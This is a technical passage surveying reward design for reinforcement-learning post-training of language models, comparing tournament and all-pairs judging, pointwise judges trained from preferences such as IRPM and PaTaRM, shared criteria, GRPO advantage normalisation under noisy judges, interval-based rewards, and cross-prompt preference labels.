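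| Advantage from these points | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.14 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |
| Advantage from all pairs | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

The policy learns mostly from the winner, no matter how many tournaments the developer runs. If running tournaments and comparing all pairs lead to different policies, the reason may be this emphasis on the best response rather than how accurately each method ranks the responses.

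Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write long answers. They sampled eight responses per prompt and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. GPT-4o had written five to seven criteria for each query in advance. On Deep Research Bench, with the same judge, the starting model scored 32.1. Training that compared all pairs of responses raised the score to 46.3 after 600 steps and 50.6 after 1,100.

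| Tournaments | Two at a time, step 600 | Two at a time, step 1,100 | Four at a time, step 600 | Four at a time, step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Scores don't rise consistently with the number of tournaments, although more tournaments should give a steadier reward. When candidates were compared two at a time, three tournaments gave the best result at step 600 and the worst at step 1,100. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. Chance is a simpler explanation, since each setting had only one training run.

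The reported gain over the strongest baseline is 4.5 points, the difference between the best tournament setting's 55.1 and the score for all pairs at step 1,100. (GDPO, a baseline with separate scores, was slightly stronger than all pairs at 50.7.) This probably overstates the gain, because it compares the best of ten tournament settings with a single run of all pairs. The ten settings average 47.1 at step 600 and 51.8 at step 1,100, only about one point better than all pairs each time. The best setting, which uses eight tournaments with four responses per call, also saves little. It takes 24 calls instead of 28, but the judge reads 96 responses instead of 56.

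When a different model, Qwen3-30B, judged the policies from step 600, one to four tournaments with four at a time scored between 38.6 and 43.1, and all pairs scored 35.5. So the gains don't come only from fitting the preferences of the judge used in training. Repeating this evaluation three times changed the scores very little, though that doesn't show how much they would vary between training runs. On HealthBench-Professional, a set of medical questions, all pairs scored 51.7, and one to four tournaments with two at a time scored 51.3, 52.5, 51.6 and 51.1. These results suggest that a few tournaments can replace all pairs without an obvious loss.

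Yang and colleagues also timed the first 600 steps.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 or more | 11.5 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 |

The number of calls predicts these times poorly. Yang and colleagues list eight calls per prompt for methods that score each response separately, but three of the five methods make a separate call for every criterion, or at least 40 calls per prompt. Those three were still far faster than a single tournament, which makes seven calls. Longer inputs and waiting between rounds could explain some of the tournament's extra time. But waiting can't explain why comparing all pairs took 15 hours longer than running four tournaments, which make the same number of calls in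 total, since comparisons of all pairs don't have to wait for each other. The policies may also have learned to write answers of different lengths, which would change the time needed for both generation and judging.

Switching from separate scores to one tournament added 48 hours, while going from one tournament to four added only about 13 more. Song and colleagues try to avoid the larger increase with IRPM, which learns from comparisons but scores each new response on its own.

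## Can a reward model learn from comparisons and then score responses one at a time?

Scalar reward models already learn from pairs of responses and then score each new response by itself. A pointwise judge is harder to train this way because it writes its score as sampled text, and the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss can't pass back through the sampling. Developers could train the judge on human scores for single responses, but these cost more to collect than preferences. Song and colleagues instead treat the judge as a policy and train it with GRPO. They use comparisons only to reward the judge during training, and afterwards scoring K candidates takes K judge calls.

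A judge that reads one response at a time also can't be biased by the order of the responses. *Think Before You Score* swapped the order of image pairs shown to Qwen3.5-9B, and the model changed its preference in 54.7% of them, slightly more than the 50% expected from random choice. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, changed its preference in about a quarter of the pairs.

### From one preference to eight rewards

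Song and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people chose between two responses and recorded how strongly they preferred one. They dropped the slight preferences and the longest inputs, which left about 21,000 pairs. The judge reads the prompt and one response at a time, writes a critique, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It does this M times for each response in a pair, with M = 4 in the main runs. Because the judge samples its text at random, the four scores for a response usually differ.

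Suppose people preferred answer A about the sky to answer B. The judge gives A scores of 8, 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5, and B scores of 7, 6, 4 and 3. Write a_1, …, a_M for A's scores and b_1, …, b_M for B's. The Bradley–Terry model needs one fixed reward for each response, so Song and colleagues replace its probability with an average over the judge's random scores, p = E[σ(a − b)]. They estimate p by comparing every score for A with every score for B:

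p̂ = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j σ(a_i − b_j).

This is a *Monte Carlo* estimate, which replaces an average over all possible outcomes with an average over random samples. The 16 comparisons in the example give p̂ = 0.655. Putting the two mean scores, 6.125 and 5, into the ordinary formula would give 0.755. The Monte Carlo estimate is lower because the judge's scores vary enough that some of B's are higher than some of A's.

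GRPO needs a reward for each judgment. Grouping the terms of the double sum by A's scores gives judgment i of A the reward

(1/M) Σ_j σ(a_i − b_j),

and grouping them by B's scores gives judgment j of B the reward (1/M) Σ_i σ(a_i − b_j). A's four judgments get 0.897, 0.724, 0.575 and 0.425, and B's get 0.342, 0.516, 0.837 and 0.926. B's rewards rise as its scores fall, because people rejected B. Each set of four averages exactly p̂, so the split loses nothing.

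GRPO then standardises the rewards separately for A and for B. A judgment's reward therefore depends on the judgments of the other response, while its baseline comes from the repeated judgments of the same response. In the example, training makes the critique that gave A an 8 more probable and the one that gave it a 4.5 less probable.

### Why 16 comparisons are not 16 observations

The judge wrote eight critiques, and each critique's score is used in four comparisons. If the 7 for B was a fluke, it lowers all four of A's rewards. The estimate p̂ is a two-sample U-statistic, and for large M its variance falls in proportion to 1/M, even though the number of comparisons grows as M².

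The calculation is simplest if we count wins instead of using σ, and assume that the judge's scores for the two responses have the same distribution and are never equal. The variance of the estimated win rate is then (2M + 1)/(12M²), whereas M² independent comparisons would give 1/(4M²).

| Judgments of each response (M) | Comparisons | Equivalent number of independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
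| 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 64 | 11.3 |

With eight judgments instead of four, we get four times as many comparisons but only about twice as much information, as we would expect from twice as many judge calls.

The overlap between comparisons doesn't bias p̂, whose average is p. But the usual Bradley–Terry loss contains log p, and log p̂ is a biased estimate of log p because the logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an overestimate of the same size. For example, if p̂ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, then p is 0.6, and the average of log p̂ is −0.570, while log p is −0.511. The gap is roughly Var(p̂)/(2p²), which shrinks as M grows.

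Song and colleagues argue that because p̂ is unbiased and consistent, optimising the estimated likelihood leads to the same optimum as the exact one as M grows. That can hold in the limit, but not with four judgments. Their training avoids the problem because the rewards average to p̂ and never use its logarithm, but this means it maximises p instead of log p. The gradient of log p is ∇p / p, so the usual loss gives a pair with p = 0.1 nine times the weight of a pair with p = 0.9. Maximising p removes this extra emphasis on the judge's worst mistakes, and GRPO's standardisation then changes the weights again.

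### Five ways to reward a judgment

Song and colleagues call the reward above IRPM-Preference and compare it with four alternatives. IRPM-AUC replaces σ with a win or loss, so the reward for a judgment of the preferred response is the share of the rejected response's scores that its score beats. The other three give +1 or −1, depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The threshold is the other response's mean score in IRPM-Mean, its median score in IRPM-Median, and the far end of a 95% confidence interval around its mean in IRPM-Interval. The table applies all five to A's judgments.

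| Score for A | Preference | AUC | Mean (above 5) | Median (above 4) | Interval (above 7.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.897 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6.5 | 0.724 | 0.75 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5.5 | 0.575 | 0.5 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4.5 | 0.425 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

(With an even number of scores, the published formula for the median takes the lower of the two middle values, which is 4 here.)

Of the designs used to train Qwen3-32B, IRPM-Mean gave the best results overall. IRPM-Preference was the only one that failed to improve on the untrained model, because its scores for a single response kept spreading further apart until training collapsed.

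The soft reward always increases with the gap between the two responses' scores. Suppose that with M = 2 the judge gives the preferred response a 9 and an 8, and the rejected response a 2 both times, so every comparison already has the right order. The two judgments of the preferred response get rewards of 0.9991 and 0.9975. GRPO subtracts the mean of these rewards and divides by their tiny standard deviation, which gives the 9 an advantage of +1 and the 8 an advantage of −1, as large as if one of them had been a real mistake. Under IRPM-Mean both judgments get a reward of +1, so their advantages are zero and the update stops.

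IRPM-AUC also stops once the order is right, but its rewards depend on individual scores for the other response. Its scores varied more during training than those of any other design except the soft one. IRPM-Interval rarely gives a positive reward because, with four judgments, a score for the preferred response has to be about 1.6 standard deviations above the rejected response's mean.

*Think Before You Score* found the same contrast when training a judge of images. A soft Bradley–Terry reward pushed the scores for preferred images towards the top of the scale and those for rejected images towards the bottom. A reward for beating the opposite group's mean by a set margin didn't polarise the scores. That study standardised the rewards for both images together, so the problem can arise without standardising each response separately, as IRPM does.

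Comparison with the mean has its own weakness, which is that the judge learns nothing from a pair it consistently gets wrong. If A's scores are 3, 3, 4 and 4 and B's are 7, 7, 8 and 8, all eight judgments get −1 and their advantages are zero. The judgments therefore have to vary enough for some of them to be right. This may be why the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is, made some difference. With the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 72.1% at a temperature of 0.3, 74.0% at 1.0 and 73.1% at 1.5.

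The main version of IRPM-Mean also uses the strength of people's preferences. The scores of a response marked "better" only need to exceed the other response's mean, while those of a response marked "much better" have to exceed it by more than a point. Using preference strength raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 72.9% to 74.0%. Dropping the slight preferences from the training data had a larger effect, since training with them included gave 70.7%.

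### How accurate are the separate scores?

Song and colleagues trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise judge on the same 21,000 pairs, again starting from Qwen3-32B. They tested all the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pointwise judge | 76.8% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
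| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

IRPM scores 5.5 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model on average. About one point of that lead existed before training, since the untrained judge also beat the scalar model. Writing a critique seems to help too, since the 8-billion-parameter judge's average fell from 74.0% to 71.6% when Song and colleagues trained it to give only a score.

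IRPM and the pairwise judge have similar averages, but the pairwise judge scores 4.7 points higher on RM-Bench and 3.5 points lower on JudgeBench. Each JudgeBench result has a standard error of more than two points. RM-Bench is much larger, so its result deserves more weight, and it suggests that showing the judge both responses still helps.

A test with Qwen3-8B supports the same conclusion. For each pair, the pairwise judge generated 2M comparisons during training, while IRPM generated M judgments of each of the two responses, so both produced the same number of texts.

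| M | IRPM | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 73.7% | 75.1% |

The pairwise judge was ahead by one or two points each time. IRPM did better with four judgments than with two, but eight brought no further gain. The drop of 0.3 points is too small to mean anything.

Scoring responses separately also produces ties. Across the benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two scores for each response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one score to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. Song and colleagues count a tie as half right, so breaking the ties with the judge's usual accuracy would explain only about half of the 4.2-point gain, and the rest must come from steadier scores.

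These extra scores offset much of the saving in judge calls. Scoring eight candidates eight times each takes 64 calls, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once. But the number of scoring calls grows only in proportion to K, so scoring needs fewer calls than comparing every pair when the group is large enough. With 32 candidates, scoring each one eight times takes 256 calls, while comparing every pair takes 496.

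### What the separate scores save in policy training

Song and colleagues then used several reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the web, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. IRPM raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* or the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did. Averaging four IRPM scores per response raised accuracy to 56.6%, which was also higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge that reasons before giving its verdict. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, IRPM raised accuracy from 53.3% to 65.0%. Training on the correct answers, with four times as much data, had given 66.6%.

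For a group of eight responses, IRPM needs 8 evaluations per prompt, while the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* needs 32 because it compares each response with four others. IRPM got its best result with four scores per response, which also takes 32 evaluations. These counts are calculated for groups of eight, but the published settings for policy training list four responses per prompt.

The measured times use RM-R1 as the pairwise baseline. All three reward models started from Qwen3-32B and ran on the same hardware.

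| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Reward time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saves 61 hours of policy training, for a net saving of 39 hours. A developer who trains several policies with the same judge spends the extra 22 hours only once. The scalar model takes even less time, at 59 hours in total compared with 129 for IRPM. If everything except judging takes equally long in both runs, the figures imply that there are about 630 training steps and that judging still takes more than three quarters of the policy training time with IRPM.

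Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue against making judges produce scores at all, because they find that judges are better at ranking. They trained policies with a pairwise judge in two ways. In one, the reward was the probability the judge gave to a response beating a greedily decoded one. In the other, the judge compared all the responses in the group, and the reward was based on each response's wins. Counting wins raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 38.7%. They explain that after reasoning to a verdict, a judge often gives it nearly all the probability, so narrow and clear wins get nearly the same reward. This is a good reason not to use verdict probabilities as rewards, but the same problem doesn't affect scores that a pointwise judge writes out after a critique, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

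### A similar rule in PaTaRM

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rule as IRPM-Mean. A judgment of the preferred response receives a reward if it scores above the rejected response's mean score, and a judgment of the rejected response receives one if it scores below the preferred response's mean score. Other judgments receive no reward. The reward is 1.2 if the margin is at most two points and 1.4 if it is larger.

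Jian and colleagues also tried a constant reward of 1.3 for any positive margin, but training the 8-billion-parameter judge this way collapsed in the later stages. They conclude that the reward didn't encourage the judge to keep the two responses' scores clearly apart. Song and colleagues blamed their own collapse on almost the opposite problem, rewarding ever larger gaps. The two explanations are compatible if the best reward favours a moderate gap and then stops growing, as PaTaRM's graded reward does at a gap of two points. But the constant rule can't be the whole cause. After GRPO's standardisation, rewards of 1.3 and 0 give the same advantages as +1 and −1, and IRPM trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with +1 and −1 and no extra margin without a collapse. Differences in the data or the judge's instructions probably mattered too.

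Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, just as they don't determine the constant c(x) in a scalar model. During PaTaRM's training, the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score for preferred responses fell from 7.8 to 6.7, and its average for rejected ones fell from 4.5 to 2.0. Song and colleagues describe IRPM's scores as comparable across candidate sets, which is true in the sense that a response keeps its score whatever the other candidates are. This doesn't show that a 7 on one prompt is as good as a 7 on another, but policy training with a group baseline doesn't require scores to be comparable across prompts.

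Jian and colleagues compared PaTaRM with scalar models trained on the same data.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1% | 71.0% |
| Scalar model, 8B | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Scalar model, 14B | 89.9% | 70.9% |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2% | 80.3% |

The scalar models were better on RewardBench and much worse on RM-Bench, where they fell slightly below the untrained judges. Jian and colleagues also used the models to pick the best of eight responses. When Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, the ones chosen by the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM judge won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 14.7% for the scalar model's choices and 14.2% for random ones. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both reward models' choices won 59.9%.

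Training with rewards from PaTaRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 40.1% to 49.2%. Training with the scalar model Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B raised it to 46.7%, but that model has a different backbone and training set from PaTaRM, so the selection test is the fairer comparison. A policy training step took 25% longer with an 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM than with a scalar model of the same size, and 39% longer at 14 billion parameters.

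PaTaRM also held up well when Jian and colleagues flipped half of the preference labels at random. Its accuracy dropped and then recovered, while the scalar model and a pairwise judge both fell to about 50%. Jian and colleagues credit the averaging over repeated judgments. The weakness of comparing with the mean may also have helped, because when a judge consistently ranks a pair correctly and the label is wrong, every judgment earns zero and the bad label has no effect.

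### Should every response face the same criteria?

PaTaRM's judge scores responses using fixed criteria for each type of task, such as usefulness for conversation or correctness and logic for code, plus one to three criteria it generates from the prompt and response. On RewardBench, fixed criteria alone gave 80.4%, generated ones alone 81.2%, and both together 81.4%. These differences are small, and each figure is the best result from its training run.

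Because the judge writes the extra criteria after reading the response, it can score two responses to the same prompt on different criteria. In one published example, the prompt asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. The judge assessed an answer about soaking it in vinegar on usefulness, simplicity and safety, and gave it 8.3. For an answer about scrubbing with a brush, the judge added comprehensiveness, gave it 4 out of 10 on that criterion, and gave a final score of 4.8. The vinegar answer is clearly better, but part of the gap comes from the comprehensiveness criterion, which the judge applied only to the brush answer.

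*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write its criteria from the prompt alone and use them for every response. In a first test with Qwen3-Max, without any training, shared criteria beat separate criteria for each response by 0.3 points on RewardBench (two responses per prompt), 1.0 on RewardBench 2 (four) and 1.5 on RM-Bench (six). This fits the idea that shared criteria matter more in larger groups, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

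They then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on about 5,700 pairs. For each prompt, the judge writes several sets of criteria and scores both responses M times under each set. As in IRPM-AUC, the reward for a judgment of the preferred response is the share of the rejected response's scores that it beats. The reward for a judgment of the rejected response is the share of the preferred response's scores that it falls below. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of all M² comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. Varying the criteria helped more than repeating judgments under the same criteria. The average across five benchmarks was 77.4% with four sets and two judgments of each response per set, and 74.4% with two sets and four judgments.

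Hu and colleagues used this judge to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and tested the policy on the second version of Arena-Hard.

| Criteria | Candidates (K) | Scores per response | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 9.8% | 14.4% |
| Separate for each response | 4 | 1 | 12.9% | 37.6% |
| Shared | 4 | 1 | 16.3% | 42.9% |
| Shared | 4 | 4 | 17.6% | 48.0% |
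| Separate for each response | 8 | 1 | 13.5% | 39.9% |
| Shared | 8 | 1 | 18.2% | 49.1% |

Shared criteria improved the policy at both group sizes, and the gains were larger than the margins of error, which were one to three points. The judge with separate criteria had its own training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance in that run.

The table also compares two ways to use more judge calls. Scoring eight candidates once each takes 8 calls per prompt and did slightly better on both tests than scoring four candidates four times each, which takes 16. The difference is within the margin of error, and eight candidates take more compute to generate than four. But where judging is the slowest step, as it was in Song and colleagues' timings, these results favour sampling more candidates over scoring the same ones repeatedly.

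## When do the other responses make a poor baseline?

Sampling more candidates helps only if their rewards differ. Suppose a program marks eight answers to a mathematics problem and finds all of them right. Every reward and every baseline is 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight answers are wrong.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all K candidates get the same mark with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K. With eight candidates, this probability is less than 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. Early in the training runs in *Reasoning Arena*, most groups with identical marks were all wrong, but all-correct groups became more common as the policy improved.

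For right-or-wrong marks, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) writes the GRPO update for one prompt as s × (d_right − d_wrong), where s is the standard deviation of the marks, and d_right and d_wrong are the average direction terms of the right and wrong answers. Without GRPO's division by s, the factor s becomes s². Either way, there is no update when all the answers get the same mark, because s is then zero.

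These zeros don't bias the gradient, because the proof that leave-one-out is unbiased averages over all groups, including those with identical rewards. But the computation used to generate the eight responses is wasted, since the model learns nothing from them. Dynamic sampling replaces such groups but doesn't recover that computation.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes an advantage of +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of the rest of the group, so every group produces an update. This advantage equals 2(r − ½), which is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of ½ and a doubled step. Its average update points in the same direction as before, but the updates are noisier. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, r − ½ has an average square of 0.25, compared with 0.054 for the leave-one-out advantage with eight candidates.

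*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial responses with a reward of zero to groups in which every answer is right. Adding one to a group of eight right answers gives each right answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each 0.97. The advantage keeps growing as the developer adds more, but the paper reports that larger advantages don't lead to better performance. Every right answer in a group also gets the same advantage, whether the solution was careful or lucky.

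### Sending identical groups to a judge

*Reasoning Arena* looks for differences in the reasoning instead. If a group has both right and wrong answers, the program's marks remain the rewards. If all the marks are the same, a language model judge compares the candidates' written reasoning, or *traces*, in pairs. In one published example, the problem is to count the domains on which a function takes exactly three given values, and two traces reach the correct answer of 9. The judge prefers the trace that explains why the domain can't contain any other points.

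A live version of the method makes fewer judge calls by comparing each new trace with only the best, median and worst of those that have already arrived. In a group of eight, the second trace can be compared with one other, the third with two, and each of the last five with three, so the method makes at most 1 + 2 + 15 = 18 calls instead of 28. The system shows each pair in a random order.

Raw win rates would be misleading here because the traces are compared with different opponents. Suppose two traces each lose to the current best and median and beat the current worst, so both win one comparison in three. The median changes as traces arrive, so suppose the first trace lost to a median with a Bradley–Terry reward of 1 and the second to a median with a reward of −1. If the best has a reward of 2 and the worst −2 in both cases, the rewards that best fit these results are about −0.7 for the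 first trace and −1.6 for the second. An early trace that becomes the current best or worst is also compared with nearly every later trace, while most others have only three comparisons.

The live version therefore uses all the results in a group to fit a Bradley–Terry reward to each trace. It penalizes large rewards because a trace that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite one. It then rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1 and computes advantages as usual.

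The experiments trained Ministral-3-8B-Instruct with groups of eight responses. The judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. The last column of the table averages results on four sets of competition mathematics problems, a graduate-level science test and a programming test.

| Source of rewards | Judge calls per judged group | Groups judged | Responses generated per step | Average score |
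|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 0 | 0% | 908 | 46.3 |
| Separate judge scores for every group | 8 | 100% | 712 | 47.3 |
| All pairs for every group | 28 | 100% | 465 | 51.6 |
| Program, separate scores for identical groups | 8 | 47% | 660 | 51.3 |
| Program, all pairs for identical groups | 28 | 45% | 459 | 53.5 |
| Program, live tournament for identical groups | at most 18 | 43% | 455 | 53.9 |

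The live tournament raised the average by 7.6 points over the program's marks alone. It also halved the number of responses generated per step, because the system no longer had to replace identical groups. It needed fewer than eight judge calls per group, averaged over all groups. Its average was 0.4 points higher than that of comparing all pairs, but the results were mixed. Comparing all pairs did about three points better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, while the live tournament did four points better on the 2026 one. It is therefore safer to conclude that the tournament's 18 calls did about as well as the 28 needed to compare all pairs.

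Comparing all pairs in every group scored 1.9 points lower than using the judge only for groups whose responses all had the same mark, which suggests that a judge shouldn't replace reliable marks. Comparing all pairs scored 2.2 points higher than scoring responses separately, but this difference is harder to interpret because the separate scores could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Many groups probably still had identical rewards after separate scoring, which would explain why that method had to generate 660 responses per step instead of 459. A finer scale might have closed part of the gap.

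The judge also saw the correct answer and was far larger than the policy, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's knowledge. Two smaller judges, with 235 and 122 billion parameters, also gave substantial gains over the program's marks. Training steps took 27% less time with the live tournament and 41% less with all pairs, but these figures don't account for the additional hardware that runs the judge.

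### Nearly equal candidates and a noisy judge

When candidates are nearly equal, GRPO's division by s gives a judge's slight preferences about as much weight as the difference between right and wrong answers in another group.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After division by s, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case in which seven of eight candidates have equal rewards and the eighth is slightly ahead. With a standard deviation computed using K − 1 in place of K, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, the same as if it were the only right answer in the group. The rewards in that study are estimated from people's choices, so a single person's vote can create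 the gap.

Suppose a noisy judge's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows groups of eight responses whose true quality varies by different amounts.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Standard deviation of scores | Share of score variance due to noise | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.06 | 6% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% | 14% |
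| 0.2 | 0.54 | 86% | 33% |

The last column follows a calculation in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) and is for a response whose true quality is one standard deviation above the group's average. Most responses are closer to the average, so training encourages or discourages them by mistake even more often. When ArenaRL scored one group repeatedly, random variation was about as large as the differences between candidates, which suggests that the bottom row is realistic.

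Dividing by s doesn't change any of these signs, but it gives the unreliable group as much weight as the reliable one. Without the division, advantages in the bottom row would be about a quarter the size of those in the top row. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a matching lower bound on the noise in the gradient. If the judge's errors stay the same and the spread of the rewards halves, the bound quadruples.

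*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested training without dividing by s. With a Bradley–Terry reward model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the creative-writing win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing the division had little effect in mathematics with right-or-wrong marks, where s varies much less between groups.

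Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause trouble when a response has several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correctness and another for following the required format. Over five runs, the model used the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and never without the division. Standardising each reward separately before adding them gave 81%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that, with a bonus for varied answers, the division shifted the final balance between two answers by up to 19 percentage points.

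*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* recommends dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as RLOO++ does, to avoid magnifying close groups. A developer can also reduce the noise by asking the judge about each pair more than once. In the RRC experiments, Wang and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter judge about each pair eight times and took the majority verdict, adjusting for verdicts that formed a cycle. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 38.7% to 40.0%, but the method required eight times as many judge calls.

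### Comparing intervals instead of scores

A score of 0.65 should count for less when it comes from a judge that is often wrong about similar responses. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) replace each score with an interval. They measure how far predicted rewards fall from the true ones on responses whose true rewards are known, then make the intervals wide enough to contain the true reward about 90% of the time. During training, they give more weight to the known examples that resemble the policy's current responses.

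If response i has an interval with midpoint c_i and half-width h_i, its advantage is

A_i = (1/K) Σ_{j≠i} w_ij (c_i − c_j), where w_ij = λ / (h_i + h_j + λ).

The weight w_ij is 1 when both intervals have zero width and falls as either one widens, at a rate controlled by the constant λ. If every interval has zero width, the formula gives each reward minus the group mean. The table works through an example from Lee and colleagues with λ = 1.

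| Response | Interval | True reward | Advantage from midpoints | Advantage from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.54 | +0.113 | +0.082 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

Response 2 is the best. Training on the midpoints alone would discourage it slightly, because response 1 has a high but very uncertain score. Using the intervals gives less weight to the comparison with response 1, which makes response 2's advantage positive. An earlier method, UARM, scales each advantage according to the width of that response's own interval, so it can change the size of an advantage but never its sign.

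The correction is small, though, and Response 1 still gets by far the largest advantage. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no half-width can exceed 0.5, and with λ = 1 no weight can fall below one half. In a second example, from a real training log, one answer is wrong and seven are right. One of the right answers has a wide interval, and its advantage changes from about −0.002 to +0.003, while the wrong answer's is about −0.6. Correcting the sign of an advantage that close to zero is unlikely to account for a large improvement. The change in the relative size of the other advantages may matter more.

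Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy problem in which GPT-2-small had to learn a hidden rule for choosing among ten words. Range-GRPO averaged 39.4% accuracy over three runs, compared with 31.8% for the best method based on single scores. The standard errors are roughly 4 and 8 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

In the main experiment they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics problems with known answers and 1,024 questions from other subjects without them.

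| Method | Mathematics average | Average on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| UARM | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| TraPO | 40.6% | 52.9% |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7% | 56.6% |
| Training with all answers known | 41.9% | 57.8% |

TraPO uses the problems with known answers to decide which of the other questions to learn from. Range-GRPO did better than both TraPO and UARM, and used 18% fewer generated responses than TraPO, counting the judge's output. But each method was run only once, and UARM used a different reward model. The comparison also lacks a run using only the midpoints of the same intervals, which would show how much the pairwise weights contributed.

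### Responses too alike to train a reward model

Similar candidates also cause problems earlier, when people compare them to train the reward model. If two answers are almost equally good, the annotator's choice is close to random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suggest comparing responses to different prompts. For example, an annotator might decide whether an answer about the sky answers its question better than an answer about tax law answers its own.

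Sun and colleagues argue that two responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and rewards for one prompt are normally distributed with variance 1, annotators pick the better of two random responses to that prompt 67.5% of the time. If average quality also varies between prompts with variance 1, they pick the better of two responses to different prompts 72.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that comparisons across prompts give more accurate labels on average for a broad class of distributions with a single, symmetric peak.

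More accurate labels aren't necessarily more useful. A label can be right simply because one prompt is easier to answer well, which doesn't help a reward model learn which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested the trained reward models by using each to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt. With 40,000 labelled pairs, the models trained on comparisons across prompts made better selections on two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from six language models.

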